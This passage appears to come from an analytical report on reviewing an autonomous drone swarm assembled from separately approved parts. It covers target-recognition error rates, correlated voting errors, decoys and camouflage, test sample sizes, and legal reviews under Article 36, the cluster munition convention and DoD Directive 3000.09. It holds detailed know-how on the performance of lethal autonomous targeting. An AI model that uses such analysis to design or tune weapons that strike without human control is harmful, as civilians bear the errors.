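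If errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong about a civilian vehicle is 3*f*² − 2*f*³. At a 5% false-positive rate, this is 0.725%. In theory, then, voting reduces the number of vehicles wrongly declared from ten of the 200 to about 1.5, a cut of 85%, and raises the detection rate from 90% to 97%. It requires extra flying and a working data link.

Now suppose the errors are fully correlated, so that all three munitions misidentify the same vehicles. Voting then has no effect, and the swarm still declares nine tanks and ten civilian vehicles.

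The example swarm is probably closer to the second case. Its munitions run the same software, trained on the same pictures, so their classifications can differ only when their sensors pick up different things. If one copy mistakes a tracked excavator with its arm stretched forward for a tank, another copy viewing it from a similar angle in the same light will very likely make the same mistake.

Munitions' errors can be correlated even when their views of an object differ. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, showed that this happens whenever some non-targets are more confusing than others. In his example, three types of non-target make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the total and have false-positive rates of 5%, 10% and 20% respectively, which average to 10%. But once one munition has falsely declared an object a target, that object is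 more likely to belong to the most confusing type, and the chance that a second munition repeats the mistake is 14.5%.

The effect can be much larger than in his example. Suppose that 20 of the 200 civilian vehicles are lookalikes, such as diggers and tracked farm machines, each with a 40% chance of a false declaration, and that the other 180 each have a chance of about 1.1%. The average is still 5%, and a single look still produces ten wrong declarations. With a two-out-of-three vote, the swarm wrongly declares about seven vehicles, nearly all of them lookalikes. The vote prevents almost all the errors on ordinary vehicles, but those were only about two of the original ten.

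| Arrangement, at a 5% average false-positive rate | Tanks declared | Civilian vehicles declared | Strikes on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, no vote | 9 | 10 | About 6 |
| Vote, independent errors | 9.7 | 1.5 | About 1.5 |
| Vote, 20 confusing vehicles | 9 to 9.7 | About 7 | About 5 |
| Vote, fully correlated errors | 9 | 10 | About 6 |

An integrator can make the errors more independent. Jacques recommends sending munitions along separate tracks and having them approach from different directions, but warns that this reduces the correlation without removing it. Using different sensors, such as radar on one munition and a heat camera on another, should help more, because an object that resembles a tank to one may not to the other. But the swarm then contains different versions of the munition instead of twelve copies of one approved version, and each needs its own tests.

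Voting also takes time. If twelve munitions divide 210 vehicles among themselves over 30 minutes, each has about 1 minute 43 seconds per vehicle, including the flight to it. If three munitions must examine every vehicle, that falls to 34 seconds. The swarm could save time by having other munitions check a vehicle only after the first has classified it as a tank, but the vote could then no longer recover tanks that the first munition missed.

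### What older American work found

Jacques taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, where researchers studied this problem while the US military was developing LOCAAS. Their papers are more than 20 years old and are of little use for judging current recognition software. But the structure of the problem hasn't changed, and the example swarm fits their models closely.

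The rate of false attacks, measured per square kilometre, depends on both the software's false-positive rate and the number of confusing objects on the ground. Jacques reports that previous analyses had found this rate to be the most critical factor in the success of such munitions. He says it would be far higher in a search for a command van around a highway junction than in a search for a missile launcher in the desert.

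In Jacques's model of one munition looking for one target in 50 square kilometres, the chance of success drops rapidly above 0.01 false attacks per square kilometre. The example area has 3.3 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so even at a 1% false-positive rate the swarm would make 0.033 false attacks per square kilometre, more than three times Jacques's figure. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.3% to reach 0.01.

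False attacks affect the model's results much less when several targets are in the area, because a munition that misses one tank can still find another. This does not make people driving through the area any safer. Jacques's measure of success treats a false attack mainly as a wasted munition, and a force can waste several and still achieve its mission. He notes that analysts could list civilian vehicles separately in the model to estimate the harm to them.

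He also tested whether a second munition should confirm a declaration before both attack. Where false attacks were common, at 0.05 per square kilometre, confirmation raised the chance of success from 20% to 49%. Where they were a tenth as common, it lowered the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. (Both comparisons assume a fairly powerful warhead.)

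Jacques calculated the large gain by assuming that two munitions flying the same path make independent errors. But earlier in the same paper, he says to expect a high degree of correlation when munitions follow the same path in the same direction. The true benefit would therefore be smaller, though his figures don't show by how much.

In a thesis that Jacques supervised, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Dunkel (2002) reached a similar result in simulations with more munitions and targets. Cooperative classification killed fewer targets when false attacks were rarer than 0.005 per square kilometre. As false attacks became more common, it outperformed the alternatives, mainly because it reduced and stabilised their rate. When munitions cooperated only on the attack, without checking classifications, they generally killed fewer targets than when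 they didn't cooperate at all. Adding task-sharing software therefore doesn't necessarily make munitions better at choosing targets, and it may reduce the number they destroy.

Making the weapon harder to trigger also reduces false attacks. Recognition software typically produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold for declaring a target. Raising the threshold spares more civilian vehicles but misses more tanks. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, treated false attacks as a limit to be traded against effectiveness. He worked out how to vary the threshold and search speed during a mission, and found that this made the weapons more effective.

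The software's false-positive and false-negative rates are different at each threshold, so a reviewer can't approve a single error rate for it. If the threshold changes in flight, the false-positive rate may change too. The reviewer needs to know the full schedule of thresholds and who can alter it.

### What changes the rates in the field

The detection rate of 90% is optimistic when tank crews are trying to hide. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told *Military Times* in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He offered no test data, but his company builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He thinks the technology suits large offensives against targets in the open, and his company leaves the decision to strike to an operator to protect civilians.

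Poor detection makes the swarm more dangerous to civilians even if its false-positive rate stays the same. At 45% detection and a 5% false-positive rate, the swarm classifies four or five real tanks and ten civilian vehicles as tanks. About eight of the twelve strikes then hit civilian vehicles, up from six, because munitions that would have hit tanks keep searching and some find civilian vehicles instead.

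Weather can have a similar effect. The *Military Times* report also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, for Maven, an American system that picks out possible targets in satellite images and other data. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere. These figures don't belong in the swarm's calculation, because Maven does a different job and the figures are old. But a drop by half between average and bad conditions would invalidate most of the estimates above.

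A sharper example came from the US Air Force in 2021, with an experimental program trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor looking at a slant. Testers then gave it images of several missiles from another sensor, looking almost straight down. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to *Defense One*'s article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

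This is one officer's description of an old experiment with missiles, and it gives no false-positive rate, since the 25% could include missed missiles as well as false detections. It matters here because an integrator could easily create the same change of view by putting recognition software approved for a reconnaissance drone into a munition. The software may have learned from pictures taken at a slant from high up, but in a munition that turns and dives, it would have to work from steeper angles and at closer range. Allowing strikes only at high confidence would not help much if the confidence figure stays high when the answers are wrong.

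Enemies also deliberately disguise their vehicles. In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL (*Zebra Trucks*, 2026) that the stripes push vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. A person can recognize a striped truck at once, but the software needs retraining on thousands of new images, and the enemy may have changed the pattern by then.

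Stripes mainly lower the detection rate, and the danger to civilians comes from how an army responds. If it is missing too many targets, it can lower the threshold or broaden the target profile, and either change will tend to make the software misidentify more civilian vehicles as targets. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, gave RFE/RL the example that software trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses. Test results for the old software may also not hold after retraining.

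Decoys, by contrast, present the weapon with false targets that match its profile. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s *Без права на ошибку* ("No right to make a mistake", 2026) describes Russian drone operators sorting real targets from heat sources, false radio emitters and a dummy made of plywood and canvas. In that case, people did the sorting. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported roadside pickup trucks with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns, probably meant to fool drones that recognise targets by machine vision. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether this works.

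Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain that detects and classifies targets. He fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not something he has observed. He also notes that a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to label it as a decoy.

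If the example area also contained ten convincing dummy tanks and the swarm declared nine of them, it would declare 28 vehicles in total at the 5% false-positive rate. About four strikes would hit dummies, four tanks and four civilian vehicles. By using up munitions, the dummies protect the tanks and some of the civilians. The benefit to civilians disappears if the enemy puts the dummies in a village, where even an accurate strike on a dummy can kill people nearby.

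Other errors don't appear in the false-positive rate. Most recognition software would classify a wrecked tank, or one on a war memorial, as a tank. If both sides use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72, the outline and heat pattern can't show whose tank it is. If three friendly tanks were in the area, a swarm that detects 90% of tanks would declare two or three of them targets, even with its recognition software working as intended.

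During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its operators fired on the system's recommendation, killing both of the jet's crew. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. The operators were there to question the classification and did not, so having an operator does not guarantee that such an error will be caught either.

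Some of the evidence is favourable. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, report that most target-recognition software is reliable only for large, clearly specified objects, such as tanks. They add that background clutter, weather and decoys reduce performance, and that most such software works with a person in the loop for these reasons. The software may well recognise a tank in an open field in good light, but the reviewer has to find out how quickly performance declines as conditions worsen.

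### The evidence a reviewer should demand

Estimating how often the weapon would attack the wrong vehicle first requires a count of the non-targets it examined, by type, and the number it wrongly declared to be tanks. Results from a hundred diggers and tracked farm machines are much stronger evidence than results from a hundred hatchbacks, because diggers and tracked farm machines are easier to mistake for tanks. Accuracy figures and videos of successful hits don't provide this information. Ukraine's September 2026 comparison of AI-guided drones, for instance, tested whether they could hit a vehicle after a pilot had locked on to it, so a weapon could pass every time and still attack every tractor it met.

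The count should include partly hidden vehicles and cover each kind of weather, season, ground and viewing angle the force expects to encounter when using the weapon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call for tests in changing, realistic environments that account for what an adversary might do. In practice this means hiring people to try to fool the software with paint, nets and dummy vehicles, and letting them see how it responds so that they can try again.

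If the integrator relies on voting, the reviewer needs to know how often a second munition repeats the first one's mistake, and Jacques's conditional probability is the right measure of this. For the example swarm, that probability largely determines whether voting leaves 1.5 wrong declarations or ten. Measuring it requires more than one munition to examine the same vehicles, using the software and data link they will use in war. The reviewer should also see what happens when the link fails, because a swarm that falls back on single declarations returns to the higher error rate without anyone on the ground knowing.

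Software may also score well in a trial for the wrong reason. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguishes correct identification from identification that is correct by luck. One test she takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick is whether the belief would have changed if the facts had been different. For example, would the weapon still have reported a tank if the object at the edge of the wood had been a tractor? If all the tanks in a trial stand near trees and all the tractors stand on roads, software that responds to trees will get a perfect score. Testers can check for this by swapping the vehicles' positions.

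The test must also include enough trials. To support the claim that its false-positive rate is below *f*, a weapon must examine roughly 3/*f* different non-targets without a mistake. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of making no mistakes in *n* trials would be (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the usual statistical convention requires this chance to be 5% or less.

| Claim about the false-positive rate | Error-free trials needed | Wrong declarations among 200 vehicles at that rate |
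|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 10 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 2 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.2, or one in every five launches |

If the weapon makes one mistake in testing, it takes 473 trials instead of 299 to support an error rate below 1%. Estimating the detection rate also takes a decent sample, because a weapon that finds nine out of ten tanks in testing could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

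These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred video frames of one parked car are close to a single trial. Three hundred cars filmed on one sunny afternoon are better, but they don't support a claim about the error rate in snow. A force needs 1,794 error-free trials to claim a rate below 1% in each of six sets of conditions.

Jacques explains that error rates can be measured in captive flight tests, in which an aircraft carries the sensor and software over vehicles without releasing a weapon. Because these tests don't destroy munitions and ordinary cars are easy to find, a serious weapons programme could manage several thousand examinations. Testing for rare lookalikes, bad weather and correlated errors will take more work.

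The reviewer should also ask how many times the maker ran the test. Software with a true false-positive rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. If the maker runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of being able to report no mistakes rises to about 23%.

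## Reviewing the combined weapon before it is fielded

All five parts of the example swarm have already passed a review, but for other uses. Those approvals don't cover the swarm, so they don't give an integrator grounds to skip most of this testing.

"Approved" can also refer to different checks. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, summarised in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, deals separately with permission to operate software, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. Of the swarm's five parts, only the armed munition is a weapon. A state may have approved the data link because it doesn't interfere with other radios, and the recognition software because it is hard to hack, without a lawyer considering what either would do in an attack.

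### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The reviewer checks whether the weapon's expected use would violate the protocol or any other international law that binds the state, but doesn't have to consider every possible misuse, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

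More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but the United States, Israel and India are not. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges non-parties to review new weapons, but the US Department of Defense requires legal reviews as its own policy.

Article 36 applies to states, so a company that integrates the swarm has no duty to review it. A state that buys the finished swarm must review it even if the seller's government has already done so, because the two states may have joined different treaties and may plan to use the weapon in different places. The protocol does not set a procedure or require states to publish their reviews, and outsiders seldom see one.

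The reviewer must apply general prohibitions as well as any treaty on a specific kind of weapon. The most important prohibition for the swarm is the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which nobody can direct at a specific military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu applies this ban to a swarm that Halcon, a company in the United Arab Emirates, designed to attack aircraft and armoured vehicles. He thinks the swarm is unlikely to violate the ban as long as it is sufficiently accurate and reliable. He also thinks the ban on weapons causing unnecessary suffering doesn't apply, because the drones are designed to damage objects.

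Nasu's first conclusion gives the example swarm only limited support. He understood from media reports that a human operator would select the Hunter's targets and the software would confirm them. The example swarm has no such operator, so its accuracy depends on the recognition software.

The law does not specify how accurate a weapon must be, and whether a weapon is accurate enough can depend on how a force uses it. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the Orkan rocket, fired at Zagreb from close to its maximum range, was incapable of hitting specific targets. A reviewer could similarly find the swarm lawful in an empty desert but indiscriminate around a town.

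### Whether the combination is new

The protocol doesn't define "new". Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, a weapon is new to any state acquiring it for the first time, and a state should also review an existing weapon after modifying it in a way that alters its function. The example swarm easily meets this test, because software now chooses what the armed munition strikes.

Article 36 covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, so the swarm would need a legal review even if every device in it were old. Searching 60 square kilometres for any tank is a different method from guiding a munition into a tank that someone has picked. A longer-lasting battery in an operator-guided munition would need safety tests, but it would probably not raise a new legal question unless the extra range changed where the force planned to use the munition.

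The reviewer must also decide what counts as part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that future weapons may be parts of a larger mesh of connected machines, which would strain rules written for individual weapons. If the boundary is too narrow, the review will miss how the parts affect one another, but a review of every connected computer might never finish. A sensible boundary would include anything whose output can start, redirect or stop a strike without a person looking at it, which covers all five parts of the example swarm.

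There is a reasonable case for relying on earlier reviews, because repeating them takes time that an army at war may not have, and specialists are scarce. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the division promoting the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. If every small change required a full review, forces might stop fixing known faults, or reviewers might start signing forms without reading them.

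The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum is meant to avoid this problem. Approval authorities must use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. The armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. The memorandum covers only weapons against drones. Even if its safety-review rule applied to the example swarm, the swarm would need a new review because its configuration and use have changed.

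The reviewer can reuse evidence from an earlier review without adopting its conclusion. Tests of how much armour the warhead penetrates are still valid, because penetration doesn't depend on who chose the target. But the earlier conclusion that the munition was safe to field may have depended on an operator choosing the target.

### What each approval assumed

The approval of a part depends on certain assumptions, and the reviewer can rely on it only if those assumptions still hold in the finished weapon. The assumptions may not appear in the paperwork, because the people who approved the part took them for granted.

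The assumptions in the table are invented, like the swarm itself, but they follow from each part's approved use.

| Part | What its approval assumed | What the combination removes | Evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed munition | An operator has chosen the target and can call off the attack | Both the choice and the chance to call it off | Warhead effects and safe handling |
| Recognition software | An operator checks its advice before anyone acts on it | The check | Error rates, if the sensor and viewing angle are the same |
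| Navigation without satellites | An operator will notice if the munition is in the wrong place | Anyone who could notice | Measured position errors |
| Data link | A lost or late message only interrupts the video | The harmlessness of lost messages, because the link now carries declarations and tasks | Range and resistance to jamming |
| Task-sharing software | A bad assignment wastes a reconnaissance flight | The harmlessness of bad assignments, because each drone now carries a warhead | How evenly it covers an area |

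A navigation error that is harmless when an operator is watching can become serious in an autonomous swarm. A munition whose position estimate is off by 500 metres could search up to that far outside the boundary without detecting its mistake. Since the error could be in any direction, this adds a strip of about 16 square kilometres if the original 60 form a square, an increase of over a quarter. The commander who launches the swarm has assessed the risk to civilians only inside the boundary. An operator might have recognised a village from the video and turned the munition back.

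The integrator could fix this simply by setting the software's boundary at least 500 metres inside the commander's. But someone has to compare the navigation error with the legal limit to see that the fix is needed, and neither the people who approved the navigation system nor those who approved the munition had any reason to make that comparison.

### Behaviour that appears only in the group

Some faults arise only when parts interact, and engineers call such behaviour "emergent". Twelve munitions form 66 pairs, and testing each munition alone doesn't cover the interactions within any of them.

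Suppose one munition declares a tractor to be a tank and shares this with a second, which combines the declaration with its own unclear picture and sends back the result. If the first treats the reply as independent confirmation, it has counted its own declaration twice. At a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, a single declaration about a vehicle in the example area has a 47% chance of being right. Counting it twice raises the calculated chance to 94%, and counting it three times to 99.7%, although the swarm has gained no new information about the tractor. A rule requiring 90% confidence before a strike would then permit the attack.

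If a broken data link splits the swarm into two groups of six, the software in each group may treat the other six munitions as lost and start choosing targets from the full list of tanks. Several tanks may then receive two munitions each while others receive none.

Another fault could arise because the task-sharing software was designed for reconnaissance. An idle drone is a waste in reconnaissance, so the designers may have made the software find work for every drone. Near the end of the 30 minutes, with every obvious tank already hit, such software would keep assigning spare munitions to the best remaining candidates, however poor the match. This would happen even with the recognition software and the task-sharing software both working as designed.

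The number of munitions used in an attack can also depend on how the drones interact. Halcon's chief executive said that the Hunter drones decide among themselves how many are needed to destroy a target, based on its size, shape and category. In a swarm designed this way, a single misclassification could send three munitions at a large excavator instead of one, tripling the explosive that lands near the driver and anyone working alongside.

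To find such faults, testers have to fly the whole swarm with inert warheads and deliberately disrupt it, for example by breaking the link, delaying messages, removing munitions or inserting false declarations. Twelve munitions can be divided among four states (searching, attacking, out of contact or lost) in 455 ways, without counting differences in where they are or which vehicles they have seen. Flying all of these would be expensive, so testers could simulate them and fly a sample to check whether the simulation predicts what the real munitions do.

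### When an update should reopen the review

A review covers a particular version of the weapon, but software can change within days. Retraining could change what the approved swarm classifies as a tank, even if its munitions and name stay the same.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires appropriate tests of any changes made after operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Changes to how the weapon moves from one operating state to another may require a new test of the whole system. Senior officials must also approve the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved before. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a weapon needs new approval depends largely on who makes that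 judgement.

For the example swarm, some changes should always reopen the review: a wider target profile, a lower threshold for declaring a tank, a new sensor, new rules for sharing tasks, or use in a new kind of terrain. Retraining is harder to classify because its effects are difficult to predict from the code. The force could run the old and new versions on a large set of tank and civilian vehicle images and compare their declarations. If the new version mistakes more civilian vehicles, or different kinds, for tanks, the reviewer should look again. The integrator must not train on these images, and someone should refresh them regularly. Otherwise, the software will eventually do well on the test without necessarily doing well elsewhere.

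The force also has to know which version it is using. New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rules also encourage teams to reuse existing software, which makes software approved for one job more likely to be used for another.

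KJZZ reports that when the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring may still be arranged. But a reviewer who makes approval depend on monitoring needs to know who will do it.

A swarm that learned during its mission would be even harder to review, because its behaviour could change after testing. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing needed to field them responsibly. For the example swarm, the reviewer should insist that the software stays fixed from launch to impact.

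### Cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that disperse or release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. States adopted it because older cluster weapons scattered bomblets over wide areas and left many unexploded, and these kept killing civilians for years. The convention has been in force since 2010 and has more than 100 parties, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The United States, Russia and Ukraine have not joined.

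The convention excludes sensor-fuzed weapons that meet five conditions. The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two sensor-fuzed submunitions, qualifies. The American sensor-fuzed bombs used in Iraq in 2003 do not, because each holds 40 small warheads in ten canisters.

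Whether the ban covers the example swarm depends on each munition's weight and how the force launches them. Suppose each weighs ten kilograms. If they launch from separate tubes on the ground, the convention doesn't apply, because no larger munition releases them. If a missile or one-way drone carries all twelve and releases them over the search area, the carrier fits the definition of a cluster munition. Motors and wings would not exempt the munitions, because the definition doesn't require submunitions to be unpowered. Twelve is also too many for the exclusion, however accurate they are.

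A carrier aircraft that returns to base, by contrast, is not normally a munition. A separate rule in the convention covers bomblets released from dispensers fixed to aircraft, but only those that are not self-propelled, so powered drones released this way seem to fall outside the ban. Some lawyers may object that this reading defeats the treaty's purpose, and no court appears to have decided the question.

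An integrator in a state bound by the convention could avoid the problem by putting six munitions in each of two expendable carriers, provided the munitions meet the other four conditions. The risk to the 200 civilian vehicles would be the same, because the same twelve munitions would search the same area with the same software. The convention covers wide-area effects and unexploded remnants, not software that mistakes a tractor for a tank, so the reviewer cannot infer anything about the false-positive rate from compliance.

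The two safety features are worth requiring even when the convention doesn't apply. If a munition finds no target in 30 minutes and has no reliable way to disarm itself, it could leave a live warhead in a field or on a roof.

### The comparison with anti-vehicle mines

Anti-vehicle mines also attack without anyone choosing the individual target. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines doesn't prohibit them. The main restrictions on them are in Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which binds the United States, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, among others.

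That protocol defines a mine as a munition "placed under, on or near the ground or other surface area" that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A munition circling overhead doesn't fit this definition. If a later version of the swarm could land beside a road and wait for a tank to pass, it would probably count as a mine, and the reviewer would have to apply the mine rules as well.

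Mines delivered from a distance by artillery or aircraft must, as far as feasible, destroy or neutralise themselves and have a back-up feature that deactivates them. The attacker must record where the mines are and give effective advance warning if they may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit a warning.

These rules undermine the claim that any weapon triggered by its target is automatically unlawful, because they show that states have long accepted such weapons subject to conditions. But the rules address a lasting danger at a known place. A commander can keep a minefield away from a school or mark it on a map. The swarm is dangerous for only 30 minutes, but nobody can say beforehand where in the 60 square kilometres it will strike, and the protocol doesn't solve the problem of an unknown location.

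### How the United States would approve the swarm

The United States is not bound by Additional Protocol I or the cluster munition treaty, but it has an unusually detailed public procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit them, but it requires two rounds of senior approval for most of them, in addition to the other approvals that new weapons need. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) observed in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the 2012 version of the directive focused mainly on how a weapon is designed.

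The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give a first approval before formal development begins. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

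The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research. The officials must verify that tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that the force can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training, and the force needs a way to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use. Lawyers must also have completed the full legal review.

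The second approval would apply to a swarm built from existing parts even if its integrator claimed that it never went through formal development, because the directive's definition of fielding covers any operational use, including that of prototypes. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
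- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, engaging only objects
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

The example swarm doesn't fit any of the exemptions from senior review. It attacks rather than defends, nobody supervises it, and it destroys tanks with explosives. The strongest argument for exempting it would be that it is semi-autonomous because a commander has selected "the tanks in this area". But the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, and rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Senior review is also mandatory for an autonomous weapon that modifies an existing non-autonomous one, so earlier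 approval of the parts would not exempt the swarm.

The boundary is harder to apply in combat. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm was sent against a specific group, but it would now have to search for individual tanks that may not have belonged to that group. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may do this. The article also notes that some weapons could select targets by themselves, but forces use them as semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. A swarm with a general search mode that it is meant to use would not qualify as semi-autonomous under the directive.

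The example swarm would probably fail the review as currently designed. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The swarm can stop automatically after 30 minutes, but nobody can recall it if it starts attacking tractors after five. None of its parts can reliably detect a wrong declaration, which would weaken an integrator's argument that automatic safeguards are enough.

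The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't remove the legal review that another part of the directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA. The public knows little about how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon would not disclose whether any weapon had gone through it.

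The procedure may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early November, so outsiders still have to use the 2023 version.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid update would endanger American and allied forces. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect them if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to intervene or stop an attack. It would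 also require records of how a weapon selected its targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

If the Senate version passed unchanged, the example swarm would need a redesign, since its operators cannot intervene after launch.

### How the British procedure differs

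The United Kingdom is a party to both Additional Protocol I and the cluster munition treaty, so a British review has to satisfy obligations that an American one doesn't. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre examine a new weapon at several stages of procurement and give formal advice on its legality. The ministry has described the process publicly but doesn't normally publish individual reviews.

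Britain has a separate policy for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the policy calls for "appropriate human oversight". It may stop a weapon that has passed the legal review, much as senior American officials may refuse one their lawyers consider lawful.

For the example swarm, the two systems would differ most in what each government can waive. An American deputy secretary can waive the senior review because only policy requires it. A British minister could speed up an Article 36 review for an urgent operation but could not lawfully abandon it. The minister also could not lawfully approve a single expendable carrier holding all twelve ten-kilogram munitions, whereas the US could approve one without breaching any treaty it has joined.

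### What the reviewer can decide

The reviewer can approve the swarm, approve it with limits, reject it, or return it for testing. Unrestricted approval would require evidence that the whole swarm can direct its attacks at tanks in every setting where the force expects to use it. Certificates for the individual parts would not provide that evidence.

Approval with limits makes sense if the weapon would be lawful in some circumstances and not in others. The limits should be specific enough for a commander to check and follow, such as "launch only where reconnaissance within the last hour found no civilian traffic" rather than "take care near civilians". Other limits can be built into the software, such as a maximum flight time, a boundary that allows for navigation errors, and a rule that munitions stop attacking when the data link fails. The approval should also name the software version,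 so that it doesn't automatically cover updates.

Reviewers are right to refuse approval if a treaty prohibits the design or if tests show that the swarm cannot reliably distinguish tanks from other vehicles in any realistic use. The refusal need not be permanent, because the integrator can change the carrier, add a way to recall the munitions, or put an operator back in control, and then submit the result as a legally different weapon.

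The example swarm should go back for testing. There are no results for the twelve munitions working together, no measured false-positive rate, and no evidence of what happens when the link breaks. Unless that rate proved to be far below 1%, the reviewer would have good reason to restrict the swarm to areas without civilian traffic. This would rule out the example area, which has 200 civilian vehicles.

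## Testing a planned launch against the law of targeting

Suppose the integrator completes the tests and the reviewer approves the swarm but leaves each commander to judge the civilian traffic. Approval means only that a force could use the weapon lawfully somewhere. A commander who wants to launch it over the 60 square kilometres, which contain ten tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, still has to apply the targeting rules to that launch.

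Most of those rules are in Articles 41 to 57 of Additional Protocol I. The ICRC also counts them as customary law, which would bind the United States and other countries that haven't joined the protocol. The commander of the example swarm has to finish applying the rules before launch, while the operator of an ordinary drone can keep applying them until the last seconds of flight.

### One attack or twelve

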